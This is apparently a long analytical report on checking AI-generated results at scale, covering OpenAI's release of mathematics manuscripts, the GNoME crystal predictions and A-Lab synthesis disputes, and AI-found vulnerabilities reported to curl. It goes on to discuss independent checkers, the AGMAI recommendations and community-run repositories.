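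The sample must be random. If volunteers choose their own manuscripts, they will pick famous or readable ones. Referees will also want to give up on the worst-written manuscripts, and replacing those with clearer ones would make the collection look better than it is. If referees can't reach a verdict on a manuscript, it should stay in the sample as unresolved. The calculation also assumes that referees catch every fatal error. If they miss one in ten, the limit rises from about 20 manuscripts to 23.

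The conclusion is weakened further if the manuscripts rely on one another. A referee normally accepts the theorems that a paper cites, so checking the paper may show only that it is correct if those theorems are. Even if only 20 manuscripts contain errors of their own, many more could depend on them. Referees would have to trace each sampled proof back through every unformalised result it uses, which means more reading.

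Giving each group of referees a whole result family would save effort, since related papers share their background, but it could make the sample less informative. If papers in a family tend to be right or wrong together, 60 manuscripts from 20 families of three count for little more than 20 separate ones. With 20 clean readings, the upper limit is about 14%, or 58 manuscripts.

A clean sample also doesn't show that any particular one of the 359 manuscripts outside it is correct. The 5% limit applies to the whole collection, and a long proof in a difficult field may be far more likely to be wrong than a short one. Up to about 20 of the unread manuscripts could still be wrong, and the sample doesn't show which. A mathematician who wants to build on one of them still needs either a Lean proof of its theorem or somebody to read the existing proof.

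## Checking large batches where no proof checker exists

A referee can find a whole mathematical argument on the page, but a chemist can't tell from a file whether a predicted crystal will form, and no proof can establish that a software bug is serious enough to count as a security flaw. In chemistry and software, somebody has to run a test and decide what the result means. Chemists have faced a very large batch of AI-generated claims since 2023, and software maintainers a growing stream since 2025, so both groups have experience that mathematicians lack.

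### GNoME's list of stable crystals

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that Google DeepMind's AI tool GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. The company called this "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The scientific paper claimed a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

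GNoME was trained on earlier calculations that approximate how electrons behave in a material. It estimated the energies of hypothetical crystals, and the team then ran full calculations on the most promising ones. A crystal counted as stable if its calculated energy was lower than that of any mixture of competing compounds made from the same elements. The listed crystals were therefore predictions, and nobody had made most of them.

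Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the first 250 entries in a showcase of 2,047, then ten random entries from the full list of 384,870. For each of the ten they found a known crystal with a matching structure. In most cases the main difference was that GNoME had given similar elements separate positions. Zirconium and hafnium, for example, are so alike chemically that in a real crystal they would almost certainly share positions at random. GNoME's calculations describe matter at absolute zero and leave out the entropy that favours this mixing in a hot furnace, so a slightly altered version of a known substance can look new.

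The sample of ten entries is small but random, so the calculation used for a sample of manuscripts applies here too, and at least 74% of the list probably has such counterparts.

Cheetham and Seshadri also ran two checks on the whole list without synthesizing any of the materials. They counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. They also compared the symmetry of the predicted crystals with that of known ones. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list account for about a third of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1%. Such a large difference suggests that the artificial separation of similar elements occurs throughout the list.

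They found little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful, though they thought the method was sound and expected some of the entries to be truly new.

Whether the entries are new depends on what a checker compares. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas of crystals reported since 1980 and found no exact matches. Only 3.6% of the entries used the same set of elements as a known crystal, but 76.8% combined their elements in familiar proportions. The 5,000 came from a curated release, so they may look newer than the full list. A checker who requires only a new formula will call nearly all of the entries discoveries, but very few will qualify if the checker discounts simple substitutions, as Cheetham and Seshadri did.

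DeepMind responded in 2024 that it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. Its researchers also pointed to predicted crystals that others had made, 736 according to a presentation by Aykol (2024). These show that some predictions were right. But 736 is only about 0.2% of the stable list, and the figure doesn't include failed attempts, so no success rate can be calculated from it.

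Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author who has since left DeepMind, now accepts that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, meaning that different elements share positions. Cubuk told Nature in October 2025 that GNoME's main purpose was to point to compounds worth investigating. The same article reports that a machine-learning model trained on measured crystals predicted that 80–84% of the structures on the stable list would be disordered.

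Critics have also found duplicates on the list by computer, which was easy because DeepMind had published the data. Anosova's *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* searched GNoME and other collections for entries whose numbers are identical after rounding. By the end of 2025, some critics were calling for the GNoME paper to be retracted, according to C&EN's *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*.

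### The robot laboratory

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used robots to make predicted compounds. The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared the pattern with the prediction and adjusted the recipe if they didn't match. A-Lab reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 targets, according to Chemistry World (2024).

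Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, then re-examined those products and two more that A-Lab had made with human help. They traced the X-ray patterns from the published plots rather than using the original data files. They found problems with 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the measurements too badly to mean much. In 24, they found no evidence of the ordering that would distinguish the product from a known disordered compound.

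One of these was a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the two metals had taken separate positions, as predicted, the pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees. That peak was missing, and the spacing of the atoms was what chemists would expect from a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a material they had studied for years. Five other products belonged to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

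Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied in December 2023 that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that a human could analyse the samples better. He later told Nature that chemists usually count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

The dispute led to a formal correction, *Author Correction*, for which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues analysed the patterns again by hand and outside reviewers assessed the work. The team confirmed 36 products, judged four inconclusive, and removed one that had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates the correction to 2026 and gives the revised score as 36 of 57 targets. Chemists thus needed more than two years to settle the official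 account of about 40 compounds, and that account still allows a disordered version to count as a success.

Tests of other databases suggest that predictions often fail under a stricter standard. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients with an electric arc. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before. Ten came out disordered, and eleven separated into other substances. Three more formed compounds that had already been reported, but the team found the earlier papers only in a later, more thorough search.

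Success rates also vary greatly with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood family, and another that made none of its 15 sulfides and selenides. A failed attempt is weak evidence against a prediction, because a different recipe might work.

### Software flaws reported in bulk

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. AI systems now look for vulnerabilities in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and the programs' maintainers have to assess the findings. The best-documented example is curl, a program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, and he lists seven people on its security team.

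At first, the problem was reports of invented flaws. Curl received 20 reports in the first weeks of 2026, and none described a real vulnerability, according to ITPro. Daniel Stenberg had tried requiring people to disclose AI use, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little, according to LWN. Curl stopped paying for reports.

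By spring the false reports had almost disappeared, but the total had grown. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the rate at about twice that of 2025. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026). Plausible reports take more work than nonsense because somebody has to investigate each one.

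A good report includes a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. The maintainer runs it, checks whether the documentation already describes the behaviour, and decides whether an attacker could exploit the behaviour. Since 26 October, curl has handled minor reports in public. Each public report starts with the label "ASSESS", anyone can comment, and the maintainers then grade it as low severity, medium severity or not a vulnerability. They keep potentially serious reports private.

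On 5 November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service was right that something needed fixing in 41 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its threshold for vulnerabilities, which lowered the second figure. The fix suggested in the one completely wrong report would have introduced the flaw the report warned about. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting for attention when Stenberg wrote.

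Anthropic's figures depend just as heavily on definitions. Its public dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, of which outside security firms have reviewed 6,376, about one in six. Anthropic reports that the firms judged 94.2% of those valid, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that valid findings include duplicates and flaws that nobody intends to fix. Their severity is even less certain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings rated by both Anthropic's Claude model and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

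Garrity, who works for a security company, also doubts the share of valid findings because Anthropic's ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it replaces it with an edited version.

Finding flaws is now much faster than dealing with them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). In its May update, quoted by longform.social, Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. Curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg wrote afterwards that no emergency had arisen and that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

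### What one check costs

Referees at the second First Proof trial spent about one and a half person-days on each short AI-written proof. Curl's maintainers reached initial verdicts on the 45 reports over several days. Even if all seven members of the security team had done nothing else for a five-day week, they would have spent only about three quarters of a person-day on each report. A good reproducer can make checking much faster. When Anthropic's scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in years, the report came with a complete test setup, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

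Checking a predicted crystal takes less human attention but more time and equipment. Di Gianluca and colleagues kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week before the final measurement. A-Lab's robots tried about 3.4 targets a day, and at that rate one such lab would need roughly 300 years to try all of GNoME's stable crystals. Experts would still have to interpret the X-ray patterns, the step at which A-Lab's software went wrong.

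The time spent per confirmed success also depends on how many candidates fail. Curl assessed nine reports for each vulnerability it confirmed, so on the generous estimate above, each vulnerability took about seven person-days. First Proof's referees spent about 3.5 person-days for each proof that passed. So checking a software report takes less time than refereeing a proof, but finding a real vulnerability among the reports may not. This comparison slightly understates the value of the software reports, since most of those that failed as vulnerabilities still led to useful repairs.

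A test that anyone can repeat saves the most effort. People who run the same reproducer on the same version of curl will normally see the same result, as they would with a Lean proof. But chemists who follow the same recipe may get different mixtures and then disagree about the X-ray pattern.

In both disputes, people argued about what counted as a success after somebody had announced the number. Agreeing on a standard in advance would have shortened them. A-Lab's score is 36 if disordered versions count and close to zero if the material has to be new to science. Curl's 45 reports contain 41 successes by one definition and five by another.

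Checkers also need data that doesn't come from the people making the claim. Leeman and colleagues could challenge A-Lab because chemists had spent decades recording known crystals in a shared database, and because A-Lab had published its X-ray patterns. Anthropic withholds the details of unfixed flaws because publishing them early would help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that this left outsiders with "trust us". In place of the details, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its text. When the details come out, anyone can confirm that they match the hash, but until then the hash is no evidence that the flaw exists.

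Unformalised mathematics has fewer of these difficulties than chemistry. The manuscript contains the whole argument, and mathematicians mostly agree on what makes a proof valid. But they have no quick test that gives the same answer whoever runs it. A laboratory could provide a partial test by publishing short programs that check each main lemma on small cases. A failed case would show within minutes that a lemma is false, though a lemma that passed would still need a proof.

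## What outsiders need in order to check independently

It matters little who runs a program that tests a lemma on small cases, because an OpenAI employee and a rival would get the same answer. Most other checks depend on judgement, so a reader needs to know who chose the checkers, who paid them, what the laboratory let them see, and whether they were free to publish what they found.

Any one of four problems can make a check fail. A laboratory that picks its own checkers can pick friendly ones. A checker who hopes for more paid work has a reason to be lenient. Someone who sees only the finished paper can judge the proof but not the laboratory's account of how its model found it. A checker who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to tell readers about a fatal error.

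Few real arrangements do well on all four. OpenAI solicited the paper by the nine mathematicians who checked the unit-distance proof in May, but the mathematicians published their own version of the argument, so other people could judge it. For the June trial, the First Proof organisers chose the problems and recruited the referees. They also demanded access and transparency from any AI company that wanted to take part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, though a company can always decline such terms.

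Checkers working inside a company could see much more than those outside it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered in September to let outside evaluators in, and that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for accepting. But evaluators who work by invitation lose access to the evidence if the company withdraws the invitation.

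### How AGMAI became separate from OpenAI

By late September nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that called for urgent action from AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September 2026).

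The nine members of AGMAI are François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford), Ravi Vakil (Stanford) and Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard). Several had already worked on judging AI proofs. Gowers and Wood were among the nine who checked the unit-distance result, and Hairer and Srivastava helped organise First Proof.

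AGMAI publishes its advice and offers it to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. It has no decision-making power at these companies. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results.

Many mathematicians wondered how independent a group could be if OpenAI had prompted its creation. Hairer (2026) answered them in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* the day after the announcement. OpenAI had not contacted all nine members at the start, and only the members take part in their conversations. They receive no money, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides their legal, technical and communications support. They have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public or whose advice they may seek, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements".

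That answer is good on money and fairly good on freedom to publish, though the confidentiality exception could matter because AGMAI was advising on results that OpenAI had not yet released. The answer is weaker on how members were chosen, since OpenAI approached the first few and they invited the rest.

AGMAI's conduct is better evidence than its constitution. It began its recommendations by asking OpenAI to stop the practice the company wanted advice on. In late October it publicly pressed OpenAI to release another result. OpenAI had asked some scientists to lead the work on that result and had said it was waiting for the Lean proof. In a statement that theHigherGeometer quoted on 27 October, AGMAI replied that the Lean proof was now complete by OpenAI's own account and added that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access".

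It is harder to say whether such advice achieves anything. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi pointed out that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had any interest in meeting academic standards. Hairer had already conceded that laboratories could ignore AGMAI or use its advice for publicity. But he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about the next bad release, and that refusing would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites".

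### The recommendations of 29 September

Eight days after its launch, AGMAI published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. According to AGMAI, a "clear plurality" of the more than 600 people who answered its survey supported them.

A plurality can be less than half. People who fill in an open form within a week also probably hold strong views, so the survey is a poor measure of what mathematicians in general think. Hairer had admitted that the nine members were not a representative sample either. The replies are more useful as suggestions and objections than as a vote.

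The document opens with a request that laboratories stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. AGMAI warned that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). According to Capucci's (2026) summary of the recommendations, companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Checkers could then also question the model that wrote a manuscript.

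OpenAI did not stop, and a week later it wrote in its announcement of the October release that it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists faster. This is a fair reason to test a model, but a weak reason to test it on open problems. Problems with unpublished solutions, like First Proof's, measure a model's ability better because the answers are known. Open problems are attractive mainly because solving them produces new theorems and publicity.

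AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, accused OpenAI the next day of ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position while claiming legitimacy from the group. OpenAI had written only that it drew on AGMAI's advice, but a hurried reader could easily have taken this for approval. AHM also said the release did not advance mathematics, which is hard to defend in the case of the 7/8 theorem. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard two weeks later, some of them from industry, instead recommended lasting partnerships with companies, guided by the mathematics community, according to Harvard CMSA.

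For laboratories that carry on regardless, AGMAI recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should publish and present it in the usual way. If nobody understands the paper, AGMAI says the laboratory should release it as soon as possible with substantial supporting information, and help fund efforts to understand it without directing them.

### The October release against AGMAI's requests

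| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI provided on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | No name, only "an internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time and estimated computing cost for each result | One average: about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | The total number attempted, about 4,000, not sorted by difficulty |
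| How the laboratory chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository under OpenAI's control, with alternatives still under discussion |

OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, which excuses some of the gaps, because moving 722 manuscripts to an outside repository takes time and somebody has to run it. Most of the other missing items are records OpenAI should already have had. It must have known the prompts, and it could hardly have estimated an average computing time without some figures for individual results.

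The prompts may matter less than the table suggests. If OpenAI used one template and changed only the problem, a reader could learn almost everything from ten examples, and OpenAI could easily publish the rest. But if it gave the model hints for particular problems, the missing prompts are important, because an expert's hint can contain the main idea of a proof.

Leech and colleagues convert the average computing time very roughly to between $100 and $1,000 per result, so even the average cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. The average time also doesn't show whether most results took about three hours or whether a few long runs account for much of the total.

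AGMAI also encouraged laboratories to publish the model's first output, unedited. According to Constantin, a human edited the manuscript of the 7/8 theorem for readability. If the original text were published, readers could see how much of the explanation came from the editor.

### Why failed attempts matter

Readers of an unformalised proof need to know how often the model failed to judge how far to trust its apparent successes. Suppose a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems, and a grader passes every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. If 400 proofs are correct, the grader also passes 36 of the 3,600 wrong ones, and about 8% of the published results are wrong. If 2,000 are correct, the same grader passes only 20 wrong ones, and about 1% of the published results are wrong.

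Counting failures also changes the average time per result. OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the results it obtained. If each unsuccessful attempt took just as long, the 4,000 attempts used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 result families. The true figure could be lower if unsuccessful attempts ended early, or higher if they ran longer.

OpenAI gave the number of problems, so *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) goes too far in complaining that "we know nothing about the failure rate". But dividing 372 by 4,000, about 9%, doesn't give a success rate.

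OpenAI counts only about 234 of the 372 as full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Some of these solutions have no Lean proof and may be wrong. The figures of 372 and 4,000 may also count different things, because a result family can contain companion results, and one of these might settle another problem on the list.

OpenAI also chose which results to publish, including these 372. The model may have solved other problems whose solutions turned out to be in old papers, as happened repeatedly with the Erdős problems, and OpenAI may have left those out. It may also have held back some new results. Either omission would make the model's real success rate higher than the published figures imply. Repeated attempts would have the opposite effect, because if OpenAI gave the model five tries at a problem and counted one success, the rate per problem would look much better than the rate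 per try.

The choice of problems makes an even larger difference. Leech and colleagues count 90 results in the release that address problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model had some success with 18% of them, twice the overall figure, and the share was higher if OpenAI posed fewer. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the other 3,500 produced 282 results, or 8%. It is odd that the model did better on the more important problems. Famous problems may have a richer literature for it to draw on, or the longer list may have contained many questions that were obscure because nobody had found a way to start on them.

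OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the full list of problems, with the outcome and the number of tries for each. Outsiders can't learn from the total alone which kinds of mathematics are hard for the model, though a company might reasonably object to showing its rivals where its model is weak. The list would also help mathematicians decide what to work on, particularly doctoral students who worry that a model will solve their thesis problem before they do.

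### Checking how the model found a proof

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model, because the argument is in the manuscript or the Lean code. The number of attempts the model took to find the argument doesn't affect whether it is valid. To check OpenAI's statements about how the model worked, however, outsiders would need evidence that is inside the company.

The most striking claim is that the proofs came from a single prompt to a single agent. Its scope is unclear, because Dent reported that it applied to most of the results, while Constantin said nearly every paper. Two results, the 7/8 theorem and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class called CM abelian varieties, did not follow the standard procedure.

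A company could also send the same prompt to the model 50 times, keep the best answer, and truthfully describe it as the response to a single prompt. Marcus asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after checking it in Lean. He thought a report as vague as OpenAI's would never pass peer review. He is surely right about a scientific paper on an AI system, but a mathematics journal doesn't normally ask authors how many wrong ideas they tried first.

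An outsider with the prompt and the model could test the claim by running the prompt again. One failure would prove little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. But if the model solved a problem in 30% of runs, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%, so ten failures would be good evidence against the claim. If each run cost $100 to $1,000, the test would cost $1,000 to $10,000.

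OpenAI would have to provide the version of the model it originally used, with internet access turned off. A later version could have learned the proof from the now-public manuscripts, so its success would not show whether the original model found the argument unaided. A model that OpenAI releases to the public months later might not be the same version.

Repeating the run that produced a proof can't show whether a company trained its model on another team's unpublished drafts, as was suspected in the Navier–Stokes dispute, because a successful rerun is consistent with both sides' accounts. Only the training data and the company's records could settle the question, so a checker would have to work inside the company and be free to publish findings the company disliked.

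If outsiders can't get access to the model, the best substitute is to have it attempt unpublished problems under their supervision. A model that solves them probably has the ability its company advertises, though this doesn't confirm how any particular proof was produced.

### The cryptographers' panel of November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Lattice systems protect data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and are designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. Lean has checked the proofs.

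The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but far more slowly than an exponential. A typical example is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. When *n* is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ, though no existing computer could carry out even 10³⁰ steps.

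Most people wanted to know whether their encrypted data was safe, and a Lean proof that the algorithm works did not settle that. Two US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack breaks neither standard. The panel also expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue their move to quantum-resistant systems.

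The panel dated its assessment November, and Anthropic published the papers on the last day of that month, so the members either saw the papers beforehand or reached their conclusions within hours. Early access is sensible when an alarming headline could do damage, but it lets the laboratory decide who can prepare an opinion before everybody else. Other cryptographers could test the panel's conclusion once the papers were public, and that is a better safeguard than the panel's own independence.

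The standards agency NIST gave a second opinion on 3 December in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), saying it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST does not depend on Anthropic, but it has its own interest because it chose those standards.

This division of labour would suit some of the October results. The panel concentrated on the consequences of the proofs, which experts can judge but Lean can't. Its task was easier than most mathematicians' would be, because it had only four papers on one subject and a precise practical question to answer. It would be impossible to staff a similar panel for each of the 372 result families, but one would be worthwhile for a theorem that undermines many others.

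### Theorems that two laboratories reached separately

OpenAI published the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

It happened again a month later, on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Aaronson recorded in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large tables. The new theorem shows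 that over ordinary numbers no method can compute the permanent with only polynomially many additions and multiplications.

If a theorem is false, every proof of it is wrong, so two separate proofs make it less likely that the theorem is false, provided they don't share a mistake. They offer less assurance that either proof is correct, since a true theorem can have two faulty proofs. For VP ≠ VNP, having two proofs adds little assurance that the result is valid, because Lean has checked both.

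Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's Lean versions could reveal more about whether the formal statements match the intended theorem. Each company had to translate the theorem into Lean, and a misunderstanding in one translation might not appear in the other. A checker should compare the definitions and prove that a problem counts as easy under Anthropic's definition exactly when it does under OpenAI's. If the companies wrote their definitions separately, this would be good evidence that both captured the usual meaning. Proving that the two final statements imply each other would be useless, because any two proved theorems do.

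When two teams reach the same result, their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they worked separately. A team that knows a rival has succeeded has a large advantage, because it knows the problem is within reach and, for a yes-or-no question, often which answer to aim for. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour. Anthropic dates its algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published, which would rule out help from that publication, but outsiders have only the company's word for the date. Anthropic could have settled it by posting a hash of the algorithm that day, as it does for software flaws.

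The interval was much shorter for VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI's system took 17 hours on the Navier–Stokes formalisation, so the company is unlikely to have found, written and formalised an entire proof in the hours after Anthropic's release. It had probably finished most of the work already.

Agreement between two laboratories is weak evidence that a result is new or properly credited, because their models were presumably trained on much the same literature and could miss the same paper. The laboratories are better placed to look for errors. OpenAI could invite a rival to test the theorems in its 419 manuscripts without formalised main results, giving the rival's model the statements but not the proofs. A failure to prove a theorem would mean very little, since the problems are hard. A counterexample would be far more useful, and OpenAI could not control whether the rival published it. Both companies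 gain from a reputation for AI that excels at mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence about how the models work than about whether a theorem is true.

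## Repositories run by the research community

A mathematician who finds a counterexample to one of OpenAI's unformalised theorems could publish it within an hour. But a student who downloads the manuscript a year later might never hear of it unless somebody has attached it to the paper. Checkers therefore need a shared record that later readers will consult.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, distinguish posting a result from submitting it to the processes through which mathematicians vet and absorb new work. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem after others have read, criticised and reused its proof. DeMillo and Lipton call the October release industrial pollution. The mathematicians advising OpenAI were less hostile but made a related point. According to Constantin, they called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

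Mathematicians had objected to publishing results through company channels well before October. On 2 June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) urged professional bodies to insist that results keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues. It allows press releases and blog posts a supporting role but says they "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

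The declaration mainly criticised companies that announce a result without publishing a paper. OpenAI did better in October by letting anyone download the full manuscripts. Moving them to a neutral archive would not satisfy the declaration either, because archives don't referee papers, but it would give the community a stable text to scrutinise and a place to keep the findings.

### What a record has to do

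AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks laboratories to deposit results promptly in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. A repository should give each submission a persistent identifier, record later changes and, ideally, accept comments. Laboratories should state how far they have formalised each proof.

A persistent identifier leads to the same paper even after the files have moved. Most journals use a DOI, a registered code linked to a web address that the code's owner can update. The Leiden Declaration has a DOI from Zenodo, a public archive at the physics laboratory CERN. An ordinary web address is not enough because it can stop working when somebody renames a folder.

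The archive has to keep old versions because comments and citations refer to them. If a reader objects to Lemma 4 and the next version drops the lemma, the objection makes no sense to anyone who can see only the new text. Another paper may also rely on the lemma as originally stated.

For each theorem, the checking status should give the person or program that checked it, the version, and the date. Comments should appear beside the paper, where its readers will see them. The party that wrote the paper should not be able to delete the status or the comments. Even if an honest company never deleted anything, readers couldn't tell a page that had received no comments from one whose comments had been deleted.

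### How OpenAI's repository measures up

GitHub is good at keeping versions because it runs on git, which stores every saved change and labels each state of the files with a hash. A reader can therefore recover the manuscripts as they stood on 6 October. OpenAI also keeps a public change log there. A repository's owner can rewrite its history, but anyone with an earlier copy could expose the change.

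The identifiers are weaker. OpenAI supplied a protocol for citing the papers, but a citation to a GitHub folder works only as long as the company keeps the folder. The family numbers in OpenAI's overview have become informal labels. *OpenAI Math Collection* uses them, listing the Unique Games Conjecture as family 102, but each number covers a family of papers rather than a single paper. The catalogue's links all lead to OpenAI's files, so somebody would have to repair every link if OpenAI moved them.

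Every manuscript lists its author as "OpenAI", which Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts, calls highly unusual for mathematics. A reader with a question about a paper can't tell which employee, if any, knows the proof. The repository's general warning doesn't show how far any particular unformalised paper has been checked. GitHub lets readers post public comments, called issues, but the repository's owner can close them or switch the feature off.

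OpenAI's repository can't meet the requirement of outside control. On 6 October the company wrote that it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives that would meet AGMAI's guidelines, but it gave no deadline. Two months later it was still adding to its own repository, including its work on four-dimensional spheres. The harder problem was probably finding an archive willing to take papers that no human author would answer for, since copying 700 files is easy.

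A repository under another GitHub account would be only partly independent of OpenAI, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI. Several of the community projects also use GitHub. The risk seems small, because anyone can copy an entire git repository, but an archive meant to last for decades should keep a second copy outside GitHub.

### Where else a result can go

Mathematicians already had two places that could serve as models, arXiv and erdosproblems.com, and they built several more in the second half of 2026. Besides ProofForum and Palomar, these include the discussion site MathHelm (2026) and a project to rewrite OpenAI's papers. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced the project in *oai-math-revised* on 24 October.

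| Site | Who runs it | Who may post | Highest status for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | A nonprofit archive with volunteer moderators | Authors; newcomers need an endorsement | Posted but not refereed |
| erdosproblems.com | Thomas Bloom | Anyone may comment on a problem | Solved, in Bloom's judgement |
| ProofForum | Marco Trombetti, with friends and colleagues | People with AI-generated proofs, and their readers | Readers certify that the proof appears correct |
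| MathHelm | A committee of seven mathematicians | Researchers, under their real names | None; the site collects comments |
| oai-math-revised | Four mathematicians | Students, academics and enthusiasts | A rewritten paper that a reviewer has approved |
| Palomar | Lean's nonprofit developer and ICARM, a research institute | Authors or maintainers of a Lean proof, or people with their approval | Registered after a computer check |

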